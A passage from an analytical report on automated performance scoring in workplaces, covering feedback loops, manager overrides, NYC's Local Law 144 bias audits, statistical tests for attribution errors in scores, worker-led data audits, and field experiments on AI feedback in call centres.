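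Assigning some work at random solves both problems. A company could send one lead in five to a random salesperson and score people only on those leads. If the ranking is partly right, the company will lose some sales. For example, if the top-ranked staff close 25% of leads and the average salesperson closes 20%, it will lose about one sale per 100 leads, which seems a small loss for knowing who is good. Random assignment is also practical, since some sales call centres already route their calls that way.

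Evidence from research grants suggests caution about how strong these loops are. Scientists who win an early grant are much more likely to win a later one, but most of the gap disappears when narrow winners are compared with narrow losers. The remaining gap seems to arise mainly because losing applicants apply again less often. In a company too, some of the apparent snowballing will reflect real differences in ability, and some of the rest may arise because workers who lose out stop trying for better work.

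### Old scores in new ones

A company may also use a past score directly in calculating the next one. Suppose each year's score is the average of last year's score and this year's result. A call handler who normally scores 60 is scored 40 because of a banking outage. If her work returns to normal, her next three scores are 50, 55 and 57.5. The mistake still lowers her score, but by less each year.

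An error in an employee's score lasts longer when the score also affects her work. For example, if the lowest scorers get the worst shifts, each point below 60 might lower her next result by 0.6 points.

| | Score affects only the record | Score also affects her shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the outage | 40 | 40 |
| One year later | 50 | 44 |
| Two years later | 55 | 47.2 |
| Three years later | 57.5 | 49.8 |

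If each missing point lowered her results by a full point, she would stay at 40 permanently. A long memory is therefore a smaller problem on its own than when it is combined with unequal work. The exception is a record that leads to something irreversible. When warnings add up to dismissal, as in Amazon's warehouses, the employee produces no later results that could show the employer it was wrong.

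Managers also record more faults for people they watch more closely. Suppose two handlers each skip a required question in 5% of calls. One had a bad score, so a manager reviews 40 of her calls and 10 of her colleague's. On average, the manager will find two faults in her calls and half a fault in the colleague's. If the faults then determine whose calls get reviewed next month, the system has the same problem as predictive policing software. In simulations that used drug-crime figures from Oakland, Ensign and colleagues found that software which should have sent about 57% of patrols to the busiest area ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. Customer complaints would probably have a similar effect in a call centre, since they arrive whether or not a manager is listening.

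The evidence that mistaken scores reinforce themselves in workplaces is indirect. Employers do use old ratings in new decisions, as Meta did in its layoffs, but nobody outside the company has shown how many of those ratings were mistaken. An employer can limit the risk fairly cheaply by reviewing a random sample of everyone's calls, letting old scores expire and storing dated events alongside scores. The dated events let it recalculate a score when it learns about an outage.

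### Expectations

A score may change how people behave even if their tasks stay the same. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 online participants who played a borrower in an investment game. An investor could send the borrower 10 units of money, which tripled to 30, and the borrower then decided how much to return. A machine-learning model used the borrowers' survey answers to predict whether each would return more than 10. The borrowers said what they would do under each prediction before they learned their own.

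| What the borrower learned | Average amount returned |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 |
| Model predicted more than 10, and the investor knew | 13.45 |
| Model predicted 10 or less, and the investor did not know | 10.45 |
| Model predicted 10 or less, and the investor knew but invested anyway | 9.13 |

Borrowers moved towards the prediction, even when it was wrong about them. It also changed what they thought the investor expected, which seems to explain most of the effect. The worst result came when the investor had overridden a low prediction. The borrowers seem to have taken this as a sign that the investor expected little, though it could have been a sign of trust. Overriding a prediction made by human experts did not have this effect.

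A similar case at work would be a manager who promotes someone despite a low score and never explains why. The comparison is loose, because the game was a single exchange between strangers and measured generosity, not skill or effort. Workers may react quite differently to being scored every day.

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) examined how managers' expectations affect performance by following new cashiers at 34 French grocery stores. A computer program set the cashiers' schedules and they could not ask for particular shifts, so which manager they worked under was close to random. The study measured each manager's bias with a test of how quickly they paired North African names with words for incompetence. On days with more biased managers, cashiers from North African and sub-Saharan African backgrounds were absent more often, left earlier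 and scanned more slowly, compared with the change among other cashiers.

The average minority cashier was at the 53rd percentile of performance overall but at the 79th on days with unbiased managers. Biased managers apparently talked to minority cashiers less, and cashiers worked better under managers they later remembered. Open hostility does not seem to explain the gap, since minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them.

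The stores posted every cashier's scanning speed in the break room each week, and speed counted towards the offer of a longer contract. Even if the figures were accurate, a cashier could be blamed for the effects of the manager's behaviour. The study examined prejudice rather than scores, and the researchers had no data on who got the longer contracts, so it doesn't show a full feedback loop. It does show that a supervisor's low expectations can produce low results, and a low score could give any supervisor such expectations.

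Because the effect varied with the manager on duty, an employer could rotate managers and compare a cashier's results under each of them, as Kelley's question about distinctiveness requires, to see how much the manager contributes. It could also ask new managers to form their own view of a worker before they look at old scores. Hiding scores from workers might avoid the effect that Bauer and Gill found, but workers could then no longer point out mistakes.

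### Managers who overrule low scores

Employers usually respond to these worries by having a person review the score, and European data protection law requires human involvement in some automated decisions. Review helps only if the reviewer disagrees with the scores that are wrong. Kerry Humphreys, an accounting professor at UNSW in Sydney, and her colleagues Fangbin Lin and Mandy Cheng tested how managers choose which scores to disagree with.

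UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers were asked to evaluate a hypothetical employee, with the option of using an algorithm's customer relationship score. About 60% of the managers used the score when the algorithm recommended a high rating, compared with about 42% when it recommended a low one. Those who avoided the low rating were worried about their relationship with the employee and did not seem to have found a fault in the algorithm. An earlier conference abstract of the study, *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, gives the same explanation.

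This asymmetry offers some protection against mistakes reinforcing themselves, because a mistaken low score has a good chance of never taking effect. But it also protects people whose low scores are accurate. If 30 of 100 low scores are mistaken and managers reject 58% without regard to which are wrong, they will reject about 17 mistaken scores and about 41 accurate ones. Mistaken high scores get through more often, and in a company that allocates work by score, they also do harm, because giving good leads to a lucky salesperson leaves fewer for everyone else.

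The researchers also varied what managers could change. Letting them adjust the final rating made no difference to how often they used a low one. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63%, apparently because they felt they understood the calculation. UNSW BusinessThink presents this as the solution, but it addresses managers' reluctance to use the algorithm, which is what the experiment measured. A manager can feel she understands a formula that leaves out the phone line. Changing weights could help with attribution if one of the inputs were the difficulty of the calls.

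*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports another experiment, in which human and AI managers graded each attempt at a task as beginner, intermediate or advanced, for 0, 20 or 50 cents. Human managers gave the top grade 46% of the time and the AI managers 1%. Human managers working alone paid an average of 29 cents a round, and one of the AI managers working alone paid 18. A combination of human and AI paid 26, which differs from the human average by an amount that could be due to chance. Adding a human therefore closed most of the pay gap. It is less clear whether the humans were too generous or the AI too harsh, since the grades had no agreed right answer.

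### What an override adds

Evidence from hiring casts doubt on the case for human review, which is that managers know things the software doesn't. Carrier Management (2015) reports on research at 15 companies that made more than 300,000 hires for jobs such as data entry and call centre work. Applicants took a test, and an algorithm recommended some of them over others. Managers could hire someone else, but those who did so chose employees who left sooner. HR Dive reports that the employees chosen against the test's advice were also no more productive, which suggests the managers weren't trading a shorter stay for better work.

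On average, then, what these managers believed about applicants did not help. This evidence is a decade old, and it probably understates what a supervisor can contribute to a performance review, because a hiring manager has met the applicant only once or twice, while a supervisor may have been there when the phones failed.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on a two-year study of Amazon's warehouses and interviews with 16 workers. The tracking system often recorded less work than people had done, and a manager had to sort out the difference. If a worker spends 20 minutes clearing a spill, a scanner records 20 minutes without a scan. Some managers looked into the circumstances behind a figure, and others ignored the difference. The interviews can't show which kind of manager is more common, but they show that software may leave it to whoever is in charge to correct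 the record.

Managers may also stop checking the software's scores when it seems good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's hiring experiment, found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. A better tool may therefore get less attention. If so, reviewers are least likely to catch the mistakes that remain in a fairly accurate scoring system.

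An employer can check whether its managers' overrides correct errors or reflect leniency. It could require managers to give a circumstance and a date whenever they change a score, and record both increases and decreases. If managers raise many scores and lower almost none, or mostly raise the scores of people they have worked with for years, they are probably being lenient. If they can point to an outage, the employer should check whether it affected the other handlers on the line, since one manager's correction helps only one worker.

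An override also has to correct everything the score has influenced. If a manager raises a handler's rating but the old one stays in the file, next year's model may still learn from it. Even fully correcting the record, as Deliveroo did after platform crashes, does not restore the hours a rider could not book while the score was low.

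## How to audit a scoring system for attribution errors

An audit is a structured test of a system's scores against stated standards. Unlike a manager's override, it can find a mistake that affects everyone on a phone line or in a store. The fifth premise of the argument that AI entrenches attribution errors is that audits don't catch such mistakes in time. Most audits that employers publish don't test for them, because they check only whether a tool favours one sex or ethnic group.

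### The impact ratio

These audits compare selection rates, the share of each group that a tool selects. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that considers 100 men and 100 women and selects 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it is 1.0 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group.

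If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets the rules for such audits in the city. In an example from its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median for "culture fit", so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.82.

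The median is a poor dividing line for performance management because employers often act on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten lowest scores all belong to women. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but a company that dismisses the bottom 5% will dismiss ten women and no men.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. It forbids employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has calculated its impact ratios within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify the people the tool will assess.

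The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer whose managers give a score and their own judgment equal weight is therefore exempt. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, also explains that the law covers only hiring and promotion. A company can use a performance score to set pay or dismiss people without any audit.

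The law sets no minimum ratio, and according to DCWP's guide, an employer doesn't have to do anything in response to a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender, not age or disability.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports. None covered only promotion tools. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The true figure could be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belong to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If those applicants resemble the others, 28% do.

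The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

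The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to investigate all 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure only impact ratios.

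### How a system can pass and still misjudge people

Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female call handlers, all equally good. Half of each group works on the complaints line, where customers give lower ratings. If the bank ranks handlers by their ratings, the top half is the 50 men and 50 women who answer general enquiries. The impact ratio is 1.0, although the bank has ranked 100 handlers below equally good colleagues because of the line they work on.

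If 70 of the women and 30 of the men worked on the complaints line, the ratio would fall to 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43. The impact ratio therefore detects an attribution error only when the circumstance the system overlooks is more common in one group than in another.

A system can also pass with meaningless scores. Some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read used invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator. If an employer randomly scored its own staff of 500 men and 500 women, the ratio would fall below 0.8 only about once in 2,000 tries, so the system would almost certainly pass. With 50 of each, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 32% of the time, so a small company could fail even if its tool favored neither group.

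### Tests for attribution errors

An auditor who wants to know whether scores describe workers needs different tests. Most of the tests in the table use records that employers already keep.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Split periods | Each worker's results by week or by call | Scores from alternate weeks barely agree |
| Next-period prediction | Scores for at least two periods | High and low scorers move back towards the average more than the employer assumes |
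| Placebo | An outcome that workers cannot affect | The formula finds differences between workers that are too large to be chance |
| Moves | Scores before and after transfers, and each site's average | Movers' scores shift towards the new site's average |
| Altered records | Permission to run the system on edited copies | The score ignores a relevant circumstance or reacts to an irrelevant detail |
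| Leave | Leave dates and scores over two years or more | Scores stay low after the worker returns to normal output |
| Rank uncertainty | The number and spread of each worker's results | People on either side of a cut-off could easily swap places |
| Repeated runs | Access to the language model and its instructions | The grade changes with the run, the wording or the order of the files |

### Reliability and prediction

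For the split-period test, the auditor scores each worker twice, once from odd-numbered weeks and once from even-numbered weeks, and measures how strongly the two scores correlate across the workforce. Each score uses only half of the data, so the reliability of the full score is higher than this correlation, *r*:

reliability = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the reliability is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, and chance accounts for a third of the variation in scores. The formula assumes that luck in odd weeks is unrelated to luck in even weeks. A three-week banking outage breaks this assumption and makes the scores look more reliable than they are, as do lasting circumstances such as a highway merge. So a low reliability is a good reason to distrust a score, but a high one doesn't show that the score measures the worker.

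The prediction test checks how much of this quarter's score carries over to the next. The auditor plots next quarter's scores against this quarter's and fits a straight line. If scores consist of a lasting trait plus independent luck, and their spread stays the same, the slope equals the reliability. If the reliability is 0.67 but the slope is 0.3, much of what the score measured was temporary. If the system has already shrunk its scores towards the average, the expected slope is 1, and a lower slope means that it should have shrunk them further.

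The auditor can repeat the test over longer gaps. A lasting trait predicts scores a year later as well as scores a quarter later, so the slope should stay the same. If the slope falls from 0.6 after one quarter to 0.36 after two and 0.22 after three, the score is measuring something that fades, such as a run of good customers.

Dismissals complicate the test because dismissed employees have no later score. If the company dismissed them based only on their earlier score, their absence weakens the correlation but leaves the slope about right. A bigger problem arises where scores decide who gets the best work, because a high score can then lead to more high scores. The auditor should therefore use results from randomly assigned work if there are any.

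### Placebo tests

A call centre could run a placebo test, like the one on pupils' height, by applying its scoring formula to the time callers wait before a handler answers. Some handlers' callers will wait longer by luck, so the auditor should also shuffle the calls among handlers many times to see how large the differences can be by chance.

If the real differences are larger, handlers' shifts or phone lines are affecting the result. The same circumstances probably affect the real scores, since people who have waited half an hour are likely to give worse ratings, but the test doesn't measure the size of that effect. A clean result is also evidence only against problems that would affect the outcome the auditor chose. Queue times vary with the shift, for example, but an auditor can't use them to detect software that mishears accents.

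### Workers who change sites

An auditor can check whether workers keep their scores when they transfer. In a hypothetical example, a pizza chain's drivers average 82 at a store beside a highway and 90 at a store on quiet streets. During the year, 20 drivers move in each direction, and an app update raises all scores by 2 points.

| Drivers | Average before | Average after | Change | Change compared with stayers |
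|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from highway store to quiet store | 82 | 90 | +8 | +6 |
| Moved from quiet store to highway store | 90 | 86 | −4 | −6 |
| Stayed at either store | 86 | 88 | +2 | – |

The stores' averages differ by 8 points, and drivers who move between the stores gain or lose 6 points. So about 75% of the gap (6 ÷ 8) comes from the stores, and the other 25% from differences between their drivers. Subtracting the change in scores among drivers who stayed removes the effect of the update.

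The chain should add 6 points to scores at the highway store before it compares drivers or applies a threshold. The average driver who stayed there now scores 84, which is below a threshold of 85, and would score 90 with the adjustment.

The estimate is fairly uncertain. If luck typically moves one driver's before-and-after change by 6 points, it moves the average of 40 drivers by 6 ÷ √40, or about 1 point. The stores' effect could be from about 4 to 8 points, which is between half of the gap and all of it.

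The timing of moves can also mislead. If drivers ask to leave the highway store after an unusually bad month, their scores would have risen even if they had stayed. The auditor can look for a dip in scores just before the moves and, if there is one, use scores from earlier months. The test measures only a store's average effect, so it can't show that a particular driver copes unusually well with the merge.

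### Identical records with one change

An auditor can copy a worker's record, change one detail and have the system score both versions. This works particularly well with language models, which retain nothing from the first version when they score the second.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, act as a journal editor and reviewer for ten published papers. They replaced the authors with 40 invented names at four universities and submitted every combination 50 times. In every field, the model gave the same paper lower quality scores when its author came from a less prestigious university. An employer could use the same design to check whether a model rates identical work lower when it comes from a less admired branch office.

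The copies must not contain clues to the original person's identity or to traits such as sex. GPT-4o-mini recognised who had written six of the ten papers after the researchers removed the names, so the researchers had to rewrite the titles and abstracts. A personnel file without a name may still reveal a worker's sex by mentioning maternity leave.

To test for attribution errors, the auditor has to decide before changing a record whether the change should affect the score. Changing a call handler's name should make no difference. But if her record shows an average of 2.8 stars and the auditor changes her phone line from general enquiries to complaints, her score should rise, because 2.8 is ordinary for complaints but very low for enquiries. A system that gives both records the same score does not account for the line.

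If a language model also explains results, the auditor can add a note that the phones failed that week and check whether the model shifts any blame away from the handler. The measure that Raj and colleagues used would quantify this shift. An auditor who writes the records also knows which explanation is correct.

The question's wording can also affect the model's answer. Guey and colleagues found that the models they tested rejected disfavoured claims more strongly than they endorsed the opposite claims. An auditor should therefore ask, in separate runs, whether the handler caused a missed target and whether circumstances did. If the model agrees with both, its answers are based on the question's wording rather than the record.

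This test shows how a system uses the facts it receives, but it can't reveal circumstances that nobody recorded. Editing can also make a record unrealistic. For example, a file might place a handler on the complaints line but still contain a customer's thanks for help opening an account.

### Scores around leave

Leave has known dates, so its effect on scores is easier to study than the effect of most other circumstances. The auditor lines up workers' scores by the date their leave began and compares them with those of colleagues who scored similarly before that date but took no leave.

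How a score changes over time can show whether the formula is at fault. Suppose a company scores people on their total output over the past 52 weeks, and someone takes the first 12 weeks of the year off. Her total is 23% lower when she returns. Even if she works normally from her first day back, it stays 23% lower for nine months, then rises as the weeks of leave drop out of the total, and recovers fully in late March of the following year. A worker who was readjusting would improve gradually after her return.

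Small companies will have too few cases to see a pattern, and the auditor needs to strictly limit who can see the dates of and reasons for leave. Illness is harder to study than parental leave because people who are ill often work less well before they stop working. Their scores then start to fall before the leave, and part of that drop accurately reflects their output.

### Uncertain ranks and unstable grades

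To test a ranking, the auditor calculates the range of ranks that fits each worker's data, allowing only for chance. Software by Chetverikov and colleagues can do this. If a company warns its 20 lowest-ranked handlers, the auditor counts how many have a range that extends above the cut-off. If 15 do, the company can't tell most of the people it warns from some of those it spares.

Language models need a further check, because they may not always give the same file the same grade. The auditor submits each file perhaps 30 times, shuffles the order of the comments and of the workers in a batch, and rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Suppose a model gives a worker a 3 in 60% of runs and a 2 in the rest. If a 2 leads to a performance improvement plan and the employer runs the model once, the worker has a 40% chance of a plan for reasons that have nothing to do with the work.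 The average grade of 2.6 shows that the case is borderline.

Some systems use a setting that makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt nearly every time. Repeating the prompt then makes the model look more certain than it is. Guey and colleagues used this setting but randomly varied the wording around each question to see whether the answers changed. Consistent grades can still be wrong, for example if a model always blames the handler for an outage.

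### When unstable scores reflect real change

The main objection to the reliability and prediction tests is that people change. An auditor who treats all instability as noise will call a score unreliable even if it accurately reflects a new handler's improvement.

Comparing scores over different time gaps helps to separate chance from lasting differences. Suppose scores from odd and even weeks of the same year correlate at 0.7, while scores from odd weeks of one year and even weeks of the next correlate at 0.4. Chance then accounts for about 30% of the variation in these half-year scores, and lasting differences account for 40%. The other 30% comes from something that persists within a year but not between years, which could be the employee's skill or health, or equipment such as a phone line.

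To find out why scores changed, the auditor has to look beyond the scores. If everyone on a production line improved in the same month, the line probably changed. If new starters typically gain 15 points in their first six months, the auditor can subtract that learning curve and see how stable the remaining scores are. Changes that affect one person at a time are the hardest to explain, and the auditor may have to ask the worker and the supervisor what happened.

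The objection matters less for dismissals. A dismissal is a judgment about how someone will work in future, so a score that doesn't last is weak grounds for it even if it was accurate at the time.

### Employers, vendors and regulators as auditors

An employer is in the best position to run these tests, because it holds the records and can assign some work at random. It also has reasons to keep the results private. DLA Piper suggests that employers in New York have outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings confidential. This is sensible legal advice, but workers may never learn what an audit found.

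A vendor can compare many employers and easily run altered records through its own system, but it doesn't know what happened at each workplace. Local Law 144 allows an audit to combine data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that companies using tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to have posted some of the same results. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that judged whether tools "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

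Regulators can demand records that others can't get. Italy's data protection authority used this power to find out how Foodinho ranked its riders. New York's experience shows that a regulator also needs staff who check what companies submit. University researchers have the skills to audit a system but depend on others for data. The research on teachers was possible because school districts kept comparable records for decades and shared them.

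### Workers who pool their data

A group's records can show whether workers got the same results in the same conditions, which one worker's records can't. Ride-hailing drivers have done the most to collect group records.

People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requested this data from Uber on drivers' behalf. The records covered 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to piece together. At a workshop, fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure, including hourly pay with waiting time counted.

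Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. In the following year Uber's median share rose, and on some trips it reached 50%. Drivers spent more time waiting for jobs, and most earned less per hour, though a few earned more. Past trips also became a poor guide to what a similar trip would pay. Before the audit appeared, Uber had said its share was stable when averaged over a week.

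The drivers were volunteers, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the same year, such as more drivers competing for passengers. But the records come from Uber's own systems, so they are stronger evidence than drivers' recollections. For attribution, the loss of predictability matters most. If a driver's hourly earnings fell after the new pricing began, an app that ranked drivers by earnings could wrongly rate the driver's performance as worse.

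American drivers lack a general right of this kind, so they collect the data themselves. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built with a Colorado drivers' union, that gathered data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. The union's members first wanted to know whether the apps kept drivers from earning bonuses by withholding the trips they needed. Answering that question about circumstances would have required drivers to take screenshots of offers that vanish within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving, so the researchers measured the platform's share of each fare instead. Organisers told the researchers that the figures helped to pass a Colorado law on ride-hailing transparency.

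Calacci and colleagues also cite a study in which Rideshare Drivers United analyzed 12,000 rides by 55 drivers in California and estimated that they earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. Calacci had earlier helped build a similar tool for workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery service. Binns and colleagues describe the Shipt Calculator as a way for workers to share pay data and compare earnings.

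These audits dealt with pay, but workers could use the same methods on performance scores. With enough drivers, they could run the split-period, prediction and moves tests. They couldn't run altered records through the system without access to it, and they would see only what the company chose to record. Calacci and colleagues report that some platforms had failed to comply with Worker Info Exchange's requests. Volunteers may also differ from other workers, because people who think their score is wrong have more reason to join.

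### Tests on commercial systems

The published tests of commercial systems described here measured impact ratios in hiring tools and pay in ride-hailing apps. Economists have run the reliability, prediction, placebo and moves tests on public school teachers. Researchers have used altered records and repeated runs to test general-purpose language models such as GPT-4o-mini, which vendors build into their products. An employer's instructions and data could make a product behave quite differently from the model inside it.

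None of these studies tested a commercial performance score for attribution errors. Vendors and employers may have done so without publishing the results. An employer buying a scoring system can ask for any unpublished results before it signs, or run the system on its own past records and apply the tests itself.

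## Effects of automated scoring on output and workers

Employers mostly buy automated scoring systems to raise output and save managers' time, and audits of the scores' accuracy do not measure either. Researchers have measured the effect on output fairly well in a few call centres. There is more research on workers' reactions, but much of it relies on participants imagining a job.

### AI feedback in a debt-collection call centre

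The best-known field experiment predates today's language models. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021), Tong, Jia and colleagues worked with a financial services company that had built software to coach its debt collectors. The software transcribed calls, marked mistakes such as vague information or aggressive language, and recommended better wording. For a month, 265 new employees received a daily email with feedback on the previous day's calls. The experiment randomized whether the software or an experienced manager produced the feedback and, separately, which of the two the email named as its source, so 135 employees were told the wrong source.

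| Average collected per day, in local currency | Email named AI as the source | Email named a manager as the source |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager produced the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who got the software's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who got a manager's. Employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, regardless of its actual source. A company that openly used the software's feedback would still do about 7% better than one that openly used managers' feedback (11,212 against 10,489).

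The software seems to have outperformed the managers by finding more mistakes. Both reviewed five calls per employee per day, but the software's emails listed about 24 mistakes on average and the managers' about 11. In a pilot, the software had wrongly identified mistakes less than 1% of the time. Each manager reviewed about 110 calls a day, which leaves little more than four minutes per call in an eight-hour shift, so the software was compared with managers who were rushed.

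Employees who thought their feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. The effect was weaker among people who had been at the company longer, and Tong and colleagues suggest that companies could use AI feedback for veterans and human managers for novices. But the participants had worked there for one to seven months, so the experiment provides little evidence about veterans.

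The company gave every employee 100 randomly chosen debtors to call each day, in a fixed order, and the same mix of shifts. Because everyone worked in about the same circumstances, the comparison of collections is unusually fair, but the experiment cannot show how the software would treat an employee whose debtors were harder to persuade. The managers who took part only trained people, while the human resources department kept control of promotions and dismissals. The 12.9% is the effect of better coaching, and a score that decides someone's pay could have a different effect.

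### A newer rollout across five teams

Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied call centre agents who answer customers' questions at a large European financial company. Trainers used to pick three calls per agent to discuss at each coaching session. Both trainers and agents complained that these calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about them. In 2023 the company began using software to analyse every call, recording its topic, the customer's time on hold, and habits such as filler words. The trainers of two teams received the data in May and those of two more teams in July. The trainers of a fifth team did not receive it until November, after the study had ended.

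Calls became about a minute shorter on average, or roughly 9%. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but the increase was only marginally significant. Agents did not take more calls on an average day, because customers decide when to call, but they had more time for emails and paperwork.

The company did not randomize the order in which teams started using the software, though it said it had no particular purpose in choosing that order. The margins of error treat the 147 agents as if each had started separately, but there were only five teams, so anything that affected one whole team could be mistaken for an effect of the software. However, call lengths had moved in parallel before the change, and both waves of teams improved after their own starting dates. An improvement from the software therefore seems likely, though its size is less certain.

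Agents saw only the software data that trainers chose to show them. Because the software sorted calls by topic, a trainer could see that an agent's long calls were mostly about, for example, a customer's death. This comparison answers Kelley's question of whether someone gets the same result in other situations, and here it led to training on that topic. A manager who saw only the agent's average call length could easily have concluded that the agent was slow.

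### Which workers gain

In the European company, handling times fell by 17% among recent hires and by 7% among longer-serving agents. Other experiments have found that different groups benefited. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* describes a randomised field experiment in which an "AI supervisor" raised the productivity of the lowest-ranked sales workers and lowered that of the highest-ranked, who became less efficient in dealing with customers. In an earlier experiment by Xueming Luo and Marco Qin, summarised in the Fox School of Business' *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents*, the middle-ranked agents gained most.

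The AI supervisor was assigned at random, so regression to the mean alone can't explain the gains among low scorers or the losses among high scorers.

If the European company had ranked all its agents by call length in June 2023, the two teams with the new coaching would have had an advantage unrelated to their members' ability. An employer that introduces AI coaching team by team should not compare people across teams until everyone has had it for a while.

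### Less idle time at a gas utility

The company wanted shorter calls and larger collections, but a score can also improve without much gain in what the company wants. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) reports a field experiment at a large American gas utility that tracked its service mechanics through sensors in their trucks, computers and handheld devices. The utility classed their time as productive (work that brings in revenue), support or nonproductive. Previously, only supervisors could see the daily figures. The experiment let mechanics at four work centres see their own and their teammates' figures, with seven other centres as the comparison.

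Nonproductive time fell by 11%, but productive time hardly changed. The mechanics mostly shifted that time to whatever other use was most convenient. One participant said that the data led people to "conform, not excel", and an observer on site heard much more about avoiding attention for idle time than about doing more paid work. The response was stronger among mechanics who felt that their supervisors gave them little support.

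A manager who watched only the figure for nonproductive time would have reported a clear success. The experiment used automatic tracking with no AI judgment, but AI systems often rely on the same kind of data. The figure also became weaker evidence about the mechanics once they could see it, because low idle time might then mean either that someone worked hard or that they were careful about how their day looked.

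### Working to the score

People adapt to who or what evaluates them, as well as to what is measured. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 photographs and promised a dollar for every caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the other half that a graduate student would.

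Participants with the AI grader wrote longer captions, 251 characters on average against 229, and spent less time on each, 85 seconds against 94. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools such as chatbots, as inferred mainly from pasted text. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, those written for the AI grader were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or AI rated them. The average caption was not necessarily worse, since the extra length may have made up for some of the difference. The comparison suggests that people padded their captions when they expected a machine to read them.

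Participants competed only with others who had the same grader, so a belief that ChatGPT grades generously cannot explain the result. The use of outside tools doesn't explain it either, because captions written with their help tended to be better.

Employers have a strong reason to tolerate some padding, because automated scoring can cost much less than human grading. ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67, plus a day of programming. The three human graders, all doctoral students, took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

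According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), Amazon set a target in May 2026 for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, and ranked each developer by the number of tokens they consumed. Some developers ran unnecessary AI tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon scrapped the scheme within the month. This account comes from a trade magazine and gives no figure for how many developers ran unnecessary tasks.

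Token counts were especially easy to game, because a developer can raise his by leaving a pointless task running. A debt collector can raise her figure only by getting debtors to pay, which is what her employer wants. A manager who took a high token count as a sign of enthusiasm would have made an attribution error, because the leaderboard had produced much of the activity.

Caitlin Collins of Betterworks, which sells performance management software, told the magazine that she doesn't read a drop in activity as a loss of commitment until she has checked whether the team is overloaded or the person's situation is different. A system that only tracks activity can flag the drop, but someone still has to find out why it happened.

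### What call centre workers report

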